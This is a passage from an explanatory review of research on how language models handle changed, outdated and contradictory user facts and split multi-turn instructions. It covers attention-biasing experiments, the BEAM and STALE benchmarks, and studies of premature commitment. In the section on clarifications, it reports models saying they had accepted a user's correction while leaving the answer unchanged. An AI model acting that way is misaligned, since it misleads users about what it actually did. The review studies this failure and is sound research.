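If old values win because they receive too much attention, shifting that attention should correct the answer. The Berkeley group tried this without changing the model's weights. In selected heads, they added a bias, β, to the scores of the current value's tokens and subtracted β from the scores of the old values' tokens. In the example with four old dates, a bias of 1 would raise the current date's score from 2.0 to 3.0 and lower each old date's score from 1.2 to 0.2. The current date's share of attention would rise from 36% to 80%.

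For five models, the researchers adjusted the bias to each conversation, adding just enough, up to a limit, to reach a set ratio of attention on the current value to attention on the old one. For two others, they used a fixed bias. They chose the heads and settings on 240 of the 1,200 conversations and tested them on the remaining 960. For comparison, they left attention unchanged and inserted an assistant message just before the question as a reminder of the current value.

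| Model | Bias | Unmodified accuracy | With redirected attention | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Adjusted | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Adjusted | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adjusted | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Adjusted | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adjusted | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed | 37.6% | 68.9% | 88.0% |
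| Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed | 40.5% | 41.7% | 98.5% |

With the adjusted bias, accuracy rose by 45 to 79 percentage points, and the models kept at least 98% of the answers they had already got right. Applying the method to random heads or random positions produced no comparable gain, and reversing its direction lowered accuracy. This is good causal evidence that attention to these tokens affects which answer the models choose, including in Llama, where average attention had barely differed between right and wrong answers. But misdirected attention may not have caused every error, since a strong enough bias can also correct errors that had other causes.

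The method is much less useful as a remedy. It needs a program that finds the current and old values in the conversation, and the researchers' parser relied on knowing the possible preferences, their values and the phrases users would use to change them. A parser that can find the current value could simply print it. The test conversations also used the same vocabulary and templates as the conversations used to choose the settings. Part of the gain came from the researchers' reading of an ambiguous remark, because they gave the parser a rule to ignore the "still thinking about" messages.

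The plain reminder did better in four of the seven models and needs no access to the model's internals. If an application already keeps a reliable record of the user's latest flight date, putting that date next to the question is usually the best option. The reminder had weaker results in Llama and Gemma, so it may not be enough for a small model.

### Sleep as a model for forgetting

A more ambitious idea is to have the model itself learn which statements are out of date. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes a system called SleepGate, inspired by theories that sleep weakens some memories and consolidates others. It works on the key-value cache, the saved results of processing earlier tokens, in three stages:

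1. A tagger marks an entry as replaced when a later entry appears to concern the same thing.
2. A small neural network, the forgetting gate, gives each entry a retention score between 0 and 1.
3. A consolidation step merges related entries into a summary and discards those that are no longer needed.

The version Xie tested left out the third stage. It kept every entry but lowered the attention scores of those with low retention scores. An entry with a retention score of 0.01 lost about 23 points from its attention score, which reduced its weight to almost zero. Lowering scores is safer than deleting entries, because a user who has moved her flight may still need the old date to cancel a hotel booking.

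In a test where one item received a series of values, SleepGate returned the latest value 97.0% of the time after ten values, 73.5% after 15 and 16.5% after 30. After 30 values, 62% of its answers were old values. Xie suggests that the tagger could no longer distinguish so many similar entries, and that the small amount of attention left on each of the 29 old values added up, much as in the one-layer account.

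The comparison with ordinary attention is weak. Xie trained a model with 793,000 parameters, about one ten-thousandth the size of Qwen2.5-7B, on artificial tokens. Without SleepGate, the model recalled the value only 8% of the time even when there was just one, so nothing could interfere with it. This version had not learned the basic task, so its low scores with more values are little evidence of interference.

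Xie's theoretical argument is also too pessimistic about existing models. It assumes that a model is equally likely to choose any of an item's n values, which would give the latest one a probability of 1/n, or 33% with three values. With two old values and a current one, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 70% and 91% in *When Context Changes*, depending on the length of the text. Trained models evidently learn to favour the latest value, and a forgetting mechanism would have to improve on that to be useful.

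## Contradictions the user does not point out

A user who writes that her flight "has moved to 14 May" has told the model which date to use. Often, though, users give a second date without mentioning the first, or mention something that rules out the first date without saying so. The model then has to notice the conflict before it can resolve it, and most of the models that researchers have tested do this badly.

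### What a good reply would be

Suppose the user has said that her flight is on 12 May. Her later messages could conflict with this in three ways:

- **Announced change.** She writes that the flight has moved to 14 May. The model should use the new date.
- **Unexplained contradiction.** She writes elsewhere that she flies on 14 May, and nothing indicates which date is right. The model should point out that she has given two dates and ask which is correct.
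- **Implicit conflict.** She writes that an embassy is keeping her passport until 13 May. If she is flying abroad, she can't leave on the 12th. The model should infer that her plan no longer works and tell her.

The passport message rules out the old date but doesn't give a new one, so a model that confidently named another day would be guessing. The best reply is to say that the old date no longer seems to work and ask whether there is a new one.

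When a user announces a change, it is enough to treat the latest statement as correct. *TEPA*, a 2026 study of how language agents can discard outdated memories, tested memory stores on 300 questions about plainly stated updates. A store that kept only the latest value of each fact reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with 58.3% for one that kept every value.

The rule fails when the later statement is wrong, such as a date taken from a misread email. It also fails when both statements are right, as when a user prefers an aisle seat on short flights and a window seat overnight. *MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case a static conflict and the second a conditional conflict.

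Hiding a conflict can also make a system overconfident. *StateFuse* (2026) describes an agent that could verify a fact before acting on it. The agent acted with false confidence in 40% of cases when its memory showed only the latest value, and in none when its memory showed both conflicting values.

An assistant that asked about every discrepancy would soon become tiresome. Often the model can instead answer and mention the conflict in the same sentence: "14 May, although you said 12 May earlier." This takes a second to read, and the user can correct the date if it is wrong.

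### Updated facts in LongMemEval

LongMemEval, the benchmark that hides facts in long chat histories, has a group of questions about facts that changed. Di Wu and colleagues told the model playing the user to reveal facts indirectly, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. So a change can appear without any phrase like "has moved". But the old statement, the new statement and the question are all about the same fact.

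The scoring instructions, reproduced in *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026), allow a reply to mention the old value as long as it gives the updated one as the answer. A model can therefore get full marks without detecting that the value changed.

When Rasmussen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full transcript, it correctly answered 78.2% of questions about facts the user had updated and 81.4% of questions about facts the user had stated once. The update itself seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, while the length of the history reduced it much more. Di Wu and colleagues found that, across all question types, GPT-4o scored 87.0% when given only the relevant chats and 60.6% when given the whole history.

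### Updates and contradictions in BEAM

*Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced BEAM, a benchmark that tests how models handle updates and contradictions in the same conversations. It has 100 artificial conversations of roughly 128,000 to 10 million tokens. Each conversation comes with 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities.

A language model first wrote a plan for each conversation, for example one about a user's project to automate social media posts. A second pass added an update and a contradiction to each stage of the plan. The updates are explicit. In one, the user says that a deadline "was adjusted to April 5", and a later question is about the deadline. A reply earns credit for giving the new value.

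The contradictions usually pair an absolute statement with evidence that it is false. In the same project, the user has set up access to Twitter's programming interface but says he has never registered a Twitter developer account. The questions contain no hint of the contradiction. One question is, "Have I ever attended any real estate webinars or investor meetups?" In the ideal reply, the model points out that the user said he never had but also mentioned attending a webinar, and asks which is correct. A model judge gives the reply 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: saying that there is a contradiction, stating one claim, stating the other, and asking for clarification. The score is the average.

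The table gives the scores for the shortest conversations, which each model received in full. The last column covers questions about things the user never mentioned, which the model should decline to answer.

| Model | Updates | Contradictions | Declining to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.437 | 0.031 | 0.300 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.300 | 0.025 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.125 | 0.006 | 0.800 |
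| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.275 | 0.012 | 0.475 |

At a million tokens, the three models with large enough context windows scored between 0.107 and 0.164 on updates and at most 0.050 on contradictions. None of these models is close to the current best, so the absolute scores are out of date. The gap between updates and contradictions is more informative, because both scores come from the same models and conversations.

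Stricter scoring explains some of that gap, since an answer about an update needs only one value, while an answer about a contradiction is scored on four criteria. But a reply that repeated just one of the two claims could in principle have earned 0.25, and the averages are far below that, so hardly any replies can have pointed out the contradiction.

A few of the contradictions may also be disputable. Someone can truthfully write in March that she has never attended a webinar and attend one in April. The instructions for choosing question material asked for pairs such as "never attended" and "attended" without requiring that the attendance came before the denial. Human reviewers checked the questions and may have removed such cases. If any remain, a model that answers "yes, one" loses points on BEAM for a good answer.

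### Why contradictions are harder to notice than updates

A model only has to find one statement to answer a question about an updated deadline, and the words "was adjusted to" help it choose the right one. It has to find two statements and compare them to notice a contradiction, even though either one alone would seem to answer the question. If it finds a message in which the user mentions attending a webinar, nothing obvious prompts it to keep looking for one in which the user denied attending any.

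The entity-tracking experiments suggest that models leave earlier statements unchanged and combine them only when asked a question. If so, a model may process "I have never attended a webinar" without detecting that it conflicts with an earlier statement. It would have to detect the conflict while answering a question that doesn't mention it.

Tavakoli and colleagues also read through the wrong answers from a memory system they had built. Sometimes the system had passed only one of the two contradictory statements to the model. In other cases the model had both but favoured one, which the researchers attribute to that statement's position in the text or to how often it came up.

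A general tendency to answer rather than decline can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.800 on declining to answer when the information was missing, but 0.006 on contradictions. When it found relevant information, it almost never checked for a conflicting statement.

### STALE and implicit conflicts

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, study changes that the user never announces. Their benchmark, published in May 2026, defines an implicit conflict by two conditions. Let m_o be an earlier message that supports a belief v_o(a) about some attribute a of the user, such as where she lives. Let m_n be a later message and K ordinary knowledge of the world. The first condition is that the later message, together with that knowledge, makes the belief false:

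m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a)

The second condition is that no message after m_o, including m_n, explicitly negates the belief, corrects it or marks it as out of date. In the flight example, a is the date of the flight, v_o(a) is 12 May, and the passport message meets both conditions. "Actually, it's the 14th" meets only the first, because it explicitly corrects the date.

The benchmark has 200 scenarios for each of two types of conflict. In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. For example, a user says he cycles to work every day, and months later says he has broken his leg playing basketball. He hasn't mentioned cycling again, but an assistant that suggests a bike route for tomorrow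 has failed to infer that he probably can't cycle.

Language models wrote the scenarios, starting from a list of 104 everyday attributes. A judge model rejected pairs of statements that were implausible or too obvious, and members of the research team reviewed and edited the rest. The researchers turned each statement in a pair into a short chat and placed both chats among unrelated ones, making a history of 50 chats and about 150,000 tokens.

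Each scenario has three questions, which the model answers separately:

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds: "Does the user still commute to the office by bike?"
- A false-premise question assumes that it does. One says that the user enjoys a daily bike commute and asks for a new scenic route for tomorrow.
- A practical request mentions neither statement, but a good answer depends on the change. The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there.

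The table gives the percentage of correct replies from models that received the transcript. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 received shortened versions that kept both relevant chats.

| Model | Direct question (direct conflict) | Direct question (propagated) | False premise (direct conflict) | False premise (propagated) | Practical request (direct conflict) | Practical request (propagated) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
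| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
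| MiniMax M2.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any model working from the transcript, at 55.2%. Propagated conflicts were harder than direct ones for almost every model and kind of question. Gemini recognised 92.0% of direct conflicts when asked about them, while GPT-5.4, a leading model in early 2026, recognised only 35.0%. Settings such as the amount of reasoning may explain some of that difference.

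### Detecting a change and acting on it

Qwen3.5-27B recognised 76.0% of direct conflicts when asked about them but took only 39.0% into account in practical requests. When giving advice, it failed to account for about half of the conflicts it could recognise.

Models can miss these contradictions partly because the user's request may not mention the conflicting facts, a problem that also arises in tests of facts mentioned in passing. For example, a user who has said that they cycle to work and that they have a broken leg might ask for the best way to the office without mentioning either again.

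Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, point out that a reply can depend on an outdated fact without stating it. If a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin asks for weekend ideas, a model might list Seattle parks without saying "you live in Seattle", so a check for outdated statements would find nothing. Sun and He had models look for outdated assumptions in draft replies. The models found 44% to 100% of them when the question had mentioned or presupposed the old fact, but only 6% to 38% when the request was open-ended. GPT-5.5 had the highest score on open-ended requests, but it did worse when given worked examples or told to reason step by step. Asking a chatbot to double-check its answer may therefore not help much when the request is open-ended.

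Chao and colleagues looked for an explanation in how attention was distributed inside the two Qwen models. While processing the question, both models attended more to the old and new chats than to neighbouring chats. While processing the new chat, they attended little to the old one, so there was no clear sign that they had reconciled the two before the question came. When the models answered practical requests correctly, they tended to attend relatively more to the new chat. The researchers compared at most 20 examples per group and note that the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

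The gap between scores on direct questions and scores on practical requests may be smaller than the table suggests, at least for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a comparison with human labels, STALE's automatic judge rejected 7 of the 42 replies to practical requests that people had accepted, and accepted none that people had rejected. Correcting for this would raise Gemini's score on practical requests from 71% to about 85% for direct conflicts and from 55% to about 66% for propagated ones, close to its 92% and 69% on direct questions. The same correction would raise Qwen3.5-27B's score from 39% to about 47%, still far below its 76% on direct questions. The correction is rough because it is based on only 42 replies, none of them from Qwen.

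No such adjustment accounts for the low false-premise scores. Even Gemini accepted the outdated assumption in most cases, including some where it had answered the direct question correctly.

### How far to trust the STALE scores

The model judge is the easiest part to defend. It agreed with human labels on 95.8% of 240 replies and accepted only two of the 133 that people marked wrong, so its errors mostly made models look slightly worse than they were. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the test questions and a smaller Gemini model judged the replies, which could favour Gemini. But the judge wrongly accepted too few replies for its bias to explain Gemini's 24-point lead over the next model.

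The artificial dialogues are a more serious concern. STALE filtered out unrelated chats that might hint at the change, so that only one message caused each conflict. Someone who moves to Portland will probably ask about dentists, bus routes and rain there, and each message would give the model another clue. The lack of such clues makes STALE harder than ordinary use. It may also be easier in one way, because the surrounding chats weren't written for the same fictional user and so contain fewer plausible distractions.

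One problem with the false-premise questions is that they reach the model as the newest message in its context, even though they refer to "the user" in the third person. If a person who had mentioned an apartment in Portland later wrote "since I live in Seattle, can you recommend a dentist?", a sensible assistant might conclude that she had kept her home in Seattle. A model that treats the newest message as the most reliable would accept the premise for a similar reason. This justification is weaker for the cyclist with a broken leg, because the model could easily ask "is your leg better?"

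Some scenarios also require an inference that a careful person might not make. In one, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in her boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. The intended conclusion is that she no longer lives in Portland, but she could equally be on holiday in Arizona. Reviewers removed pairs that rested on loose associations, yet this one appears in the paper as a valid example. The comparison with human labels shows that people agree on the marking, but not that they agree on what the messages imply, because the annotators used the judge's scoring guide, which explains how the new statement is supposed to invalidate the old one.

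Lenient scoring on direct questions limits the effect of disputed scenarios. A reply passes if it recognises that the old fact may no longer hold, so "she may have moved" would be enough for the scorpion. Scoring is stricter on practical requests, where a vague reply fails, so disputed scenarios probably lower those scores somewhat. These scenarios are more likely among propagated conflicts. They can't explain why GPT-5.4 missed 65% of the direct conflicts, many of which are as clear as a new apartment in another city.

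### Newer results

Later systems have done considerably better on STALE. Sun and He used Claude Sonnet 5 to write replies and added a step that lists what has changed about the user, then tests whether the draft reply fits each change. If it doesn't, the system rewrites the reply. The system scored 73.6% across all 400 scenarios, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version.

*TRACE* (2026) focuses on the propagated conflicts and pairs a Gemini model with a system that tracks which memories are still valid. The combination scored 91.2% and 90.1% on two groups of 64 scenarios, and answered more than 90% of the false-premise questions correctly in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro had averaged 46.0% on propagated conflicts in the original test.

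Language models can therefore be kept from going along with an outdated premise. But both systems add components around the model, and Sun and He's system gave the model selected excerpts instead of the full history. Neither result shows how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would detect an unannounced change from the transcript alone.

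## How the model's own earlier replies compete with the user's corrections

Each time an application resends a conversation, it includes the model's replies along with the user's messages. A wrong guess in an early reply therefore becomes part of the text the model uses to produce later replies. Suppose a user says she is going to a conference on 16 May and asks for a travel plan without giving a flight date. The model assumes she will arrive the day before and puts her flight, taxi and hotel check-in on 15 May. She then writes that her flight is on 14 May. The context now contains the right date once, in her message, and the wrong date three times, in the model's reply.

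This differs from an old-value error, which repeats something the user once said, and from yielding to a user's false claim about the world. The user never mentioned 15 May; the model invented it, but a search of the transcript would now find it.

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which a user explains a task bit by bit. Models do far worse on these tests than when they receive the same information in one message, partly because of their own earlier replies.

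### Splitting one task across several messages

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions that models handle well in a single message and split them into pieces they call shards. In one example, a school maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%, and the model has to work out his profit. In the split version, the user first says that Josh has sold his home and asks about the profit, then gives the price, the repairs and the increase in separate messages.

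The other tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, commands for other programs, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions, and each conversation ran as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini played the user. It stated the general goal first and then revealed at most one shard per message, choosing whichever fitted the assistant's last reply.
2. The assistant replied however it liked. Nothing in its instructions said that more information was coming.
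3. A program picked out any attempt at an answer and marked it.
4. The conversation ended when the assistant got the answer right or the shards ran out. The assistant received credit for its best attempt.

The last rule favours the split version, since a model that gets the whole instruction at once has only one attempt.

As a control, the researchers put all the shards into one message as a bulleted list. Models scored 95.1% as high on the list as on the original instruction, so information lost in the rewording can't explain the results. Length can't explain them either, because every task needed fewer than 20,000 tokens and most fitted within 8,000.

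The researchers tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each instruction ten times in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Splitting the instruction lowered the models' scores by an average of 39% in relative terms, so a model that scored 90 on the full instruction would typically score about 55 on the split one. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

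In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable when the information was split across just two messages. Those instructions were more complex than most, so the drop may be smaller for simple requests.

### Lost ability and lost reliability

A lower average can mean that a model can no longer do a task, or that it still can but succeeds less often. Laban and colleagues separated these with two measures, which they calculated for each instruction from its ten runs:

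A = 90th percentile of the scores

U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

A is the model's aptitude, roughly its score on a good run. U is its unreliability, the gap in score between a good run and a bad one. If good runs score 95 and bad ones 70, A is 95 and U is 25. If only the bad runs then fall, to 30, A stays at 95 and U rises to 65.

When the researchers split the instructions, aptitude fell by an average of 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a good and a bad run on the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero still left unreliability in split conversations at around 30 points, because a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

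The division between ability and reliability partly reflects how the measures work. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores 0 or 100. If a model goes from ten correct runs out of ten to five, its 90th percentile stays at 100 while its 10th drops from 100 to 0. The whole loss counts as unreliability rather than lost ability, although the model now fails half the time. Still, the result implies that one failed conversation is weak evidence that the model can't do the task, and that a new attempt may well succeed.

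In the failed conversations, the researchers found that models often gave complete answers before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on those answers when more details arrived. Their final answers grew longer than necessary. The models also relied too heavily on the first and last messages and neglected those in between.

The simulated user only adds details and never takes anything back or tells the model that it has guessed wrong, so the 39% loss doesn't measure how often models ignore corrections. Laban and colleagues believe that losses would be larger in real conversations, which are messier. That is plausible for people who change their minds, but many people would also object to a wrong guess as soon as they saw it, which could reduce the losses.

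### Whether newer models still get lost

Laban's team has since repeated the test on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation* (2026), gives only the original 39%, so the newer figure comes from a short news report.

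The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The Decoder describes a comparison of the split instructions with the bulleted list, whereas the original 39% drop was relative to the full instruction. Relative to the list, the older models' drop was about 36%.

Other researchers have also found large losses in recent models. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on four of the six tasks, with the shards in a logical order. It averaged 48.5%, compared with a reported 92.7% for complete instructions (the four scores they list for complete instructions average 91.1%).

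Li, Li and colleagues (2026) graded only the final answer in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* and found that scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o. Grok had the best score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so a model's score on ordinary benchmarks doesn't reliably predict how well it copes when a user explains something gradually. None of these tests included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

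### The same information in a different order

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the user corrects the model. In its example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The model assumes the review is a board meeting and writes something upbeat and strategic. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem and must say why a rollout failed. The model adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone.

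They call this early posterior collapse, a term based on Bayes' rule:

p(z | D, c) ∝ p(c | z, D) × p(z | D)

Here z is one reading of the request, D is the conversation so far and c is the clarification. Suppose the board and engineering readings start out equally likely, and the clarification is ten times as likely under the engineering reading as under the board reading. The clarification then raises the probability of the engineering reading from 50% to 91%. If the model had already given the board reading a 99% probability, the same clarification would raise the engineering reading only from 1% to 9%.

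But a clarification that rules out the board meeting, such as "Actually, this is for an engineering postmortem," should reduce the probability of that reading to zero, however confident the model was. Caution about the evidence therefore can't justify keeping the upbeat tone. Lin and colleagues looked for traces of the abandoned reading in the final answer, such as leftover wording, content or structure. They didn't measure the probabilities inside a model.

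The study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 340 writing, planning and coding tasks (290 generated and 50 written by hand) in about 7,160 trials. One experiment varied only the order of the information. The table gives the percentage of successful answers.

| Model | Complete request | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2 | 50.0 | 42.8 |
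| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 55.4 | 45.7 |

Both models did worst when the ambiguous request came first. A simple preference for the latest message wouldn't obviously explain this, because the clarification then comes last. Lin and colleagues still accept that general sensitivity to order could account for some of the difference.

The type of task also mattered. In the next table, the first two columns of figures come from conversations that began with the ambiguous request. The last two come from a separate test of whether models acknowledged the correction and whether they changed their answer.

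| Task | Successful answers | Trace score | Acknowledged correction | Changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% |

Code contained about twice as many traces of the abandoned interpretation as prose did. A wrong assumption about a program's input can shape every function that uses it, while one about a memo's audience may affect only a few sentences. A travel plan falls in between, since changing the flight also means changing the taxi and the hotel.

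In at least 7.1% of the coding trials, the models acknowledged the correction but didn't carry it out. This minimum is the gap between how often they acknowledged corrections and how often they changed their answers. The share could be as high as 13.6% if every unchanged answer came with an acknowledgement. In the writing trials, models changed their answers more often than they acknowledged the correction. A reply that begins "You're right, it's the 14th" is therefore poor evidence that the plan below it has changed.

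These results need to be confirmed with other models. Both models tested belong to the Gemini 2.5 family, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged all the answers, including its own. It rated Flash above itself in all three orders, so it showed no obvious favouritism. The greater risk is that a judge misses structural traces in the answers of a closely related model. Lin and colleagues say that human evaluation is still needed.

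### Why a first guess persists

Laban and Lin both blame premature commitment, meaning that the model settles on an interpretation too early and then patches its answer when it should start again. This describes the failures well but doesn't explain why the model commits so early or why the commitment lasts.

Geng Liu and colleagues argue that the early guess is a sensible result of training. Developers reward models for being helpful, so a model that lacks a detail assumes what a typical user would want. The trouble begins when the user supplies another detail without objecting to the guess, and the model takes her silence as approval. They call this intent mismatch, and express it as a sum over the possible intentions I behind a conversation C:

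P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) × P(I | C)

R is the reply, P(R | I) is how likely the model is to produce it for a given intention I, and P(I | C) is how likely the model is to infer that intention from C. If a model solves 95% of the tasks it understands but understands only 60% of them, it will succeed about 57% of the time, even though its ability to solve tasks hasn't changed.

In a test of this idea, a second model rewrote each conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answered. This raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6% and GPT-4o mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, raised GPT-4o mini's average only to 56.5%. If the model had simply been forgetting what the user said, Mem0 should have helped much more.

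This evidence doesn't fully support their theory. They argue that larger models and better training alone can't close the gap because users leave out essential information. In this test, though, the user has supplied everything by the last message, and models do well when they receive the same information as a list. Their experiment also changes two things at once, since one of the rewriting rules they print tells the second model to use only values from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. The gain could therefore come from a better understanding of the user or just from removing the wrong guesses.

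A third explanation is that models imitate their own earlier replies, because those replies are part of the text they continue. If so, changing the replies should change the answer even when the user's messages stay the same.

### Removing, masking and replacing earlier replies

Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Conversation*, made such changes with models that answer questions about videos. For example, the user asks which object she is thinking of and gives clues such as "It collides with something blue." The video stays in the context, so the model can check an early guess against it at any time. Across 18 models, accuracy with the clues in a list was 97.0% of what it was with the clues in a paragraph. With one clue per message, it was 75.2% of the paragraph level. Compared with the list, giving one clue per message lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points for o3,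 the smallest loss, and by 42.0 for InternVL3.5-8B, the largest.

The researchers then edited recorded conversations from six models and had each model answer the last message again. In one version they deleted the model's earlier replies. In others they replaced those replies with "Noted." or a wrong answer, or restated the whole question at the end. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original replies | Replies deleted | "Noted." | Wrong answer planted | Question restated |
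|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 46.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.6 | 50.8 | 47.1 | 15.7 | 46.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 40.4 | 52.5 | 49.2 | 23.2 | 48.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.1 | 45.1 | 42.5 | 17.6 | 46.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 22.4 | 24.8 | 21.7 | 5.9 | 25.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20.8 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 26.9 |

Deleting the replies helped every model. It also moved the user's messages closer together, so the researchers hid the replies in the five open models while leaving the positions of all other tokens unchanged. Accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 12.6 points.

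The wrong answers show how strongly statements attributed to a model can influence it, at least in the smaller models. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 28.9 points, while GPT-4.1 lost only 2.2. The clearest imitation came from Kimi-VL-A3B, which answered "Noted." to 2,126 of the 3,218 final questions when all its earlier replies were "Noted."

Earlier replies also made models rely less on the video and more on the conversation. The researchers greyed out either the frames that showed the relevant event or the same number of other frames. When all the clues were in one paragraph, hiding the relevant frames lowered seven models' scores by an average of 15.0 points more than hiding the others. When the clues were split across a conversation, the difference was only 5.7 points, and it rose to 13.7 after the researchers deleted the earlier replies.

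The model's replies account for only part of the loss. In the four models for which Suresh and colleagues also report accuracy with the clues in one paragraph, deleting the replies recovered between about a quarter (LLaVA-Video) and four fifths (Qwen3-VL) of the lost accuracy. The rest presumably comes from spreading the clues across several user messages.

Replacing every earlier reply can also do harm. Li and colleagues took 2,973 split conversations from five models and replaced all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged." On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores for commands to other programs rose by 0.223, but scores for Python code fell by 0.133, probably because an earlier reply can contain useful work. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

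The researchers checked whether shorter text explained the benefit. On a subset of 264 conversations, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, so length was not the cause.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the task had hurt the result. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the score. This overstates the effect, because they chose conversations that had gone badly, and some would have gone better on a second try without any replacement. For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they therefore compared each replacement with an unedited rerun. The replacement scored higher in 57 of 219 cases, lower in 35 and the same in 127. Some replies evidently lower the score, but most make no difference, and how recent a reply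 was hardly predicted whether it mattered.

Outside these artificial tasks, earlier replies often seem to matter little. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that in real conversations, models often did about as well with less of the history as with all of it, partly because many follow-up messages contained enough information by themselves. In maths problems split over several messages, leaving out the model's replies partly restored performance.

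These experiments support the idea that a model's own text influences its later answers, but they don't rule out the other two explanations. Premature commitment explains how the wrong guess got into the transcript, and intent mismatch is a possible reason the model made it. The experiments do rule out missing information as the cause, since the user's messages stayed in the context in each comparison.

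### Starting again with everything in one message

The most effective step for a user is to open a new chat and state all the requirements at once. Models in Laban's test kept 95% of their original score when they received all the information in one bulleted list, compared with 61% when the same information came in pieces. In the flight example, the user would write that her flight is on 14 May and the conference on 16 May, then ask for the plan again.

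Restating everything in the old chat helps less than starting a new one, because the model's wrong guesses stay in the context. Laban and colleagues had the simulated user repeat all earlier details in every message, which improved results by 15% to 20% but left them below the scores for giving all the details in a single message. Warning the model at the start that the details would come gradually improved results by only about 1%.

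A user with a long conversation can ask the model to collect her requirements into one message for a new chat, as Laban and colleagues suggest. Reading the message before sending it lets her catch any date the model assumed.

A user who prefers to stay in the same chat can tell the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the corrected request. In a small test by Lin and colleagues, this raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and removed all measured traces of the old interpretation. It is less dependable than starting a new chat, because most answers still failed, and Wang and Sun found that telling models to forget outdated values did little good.

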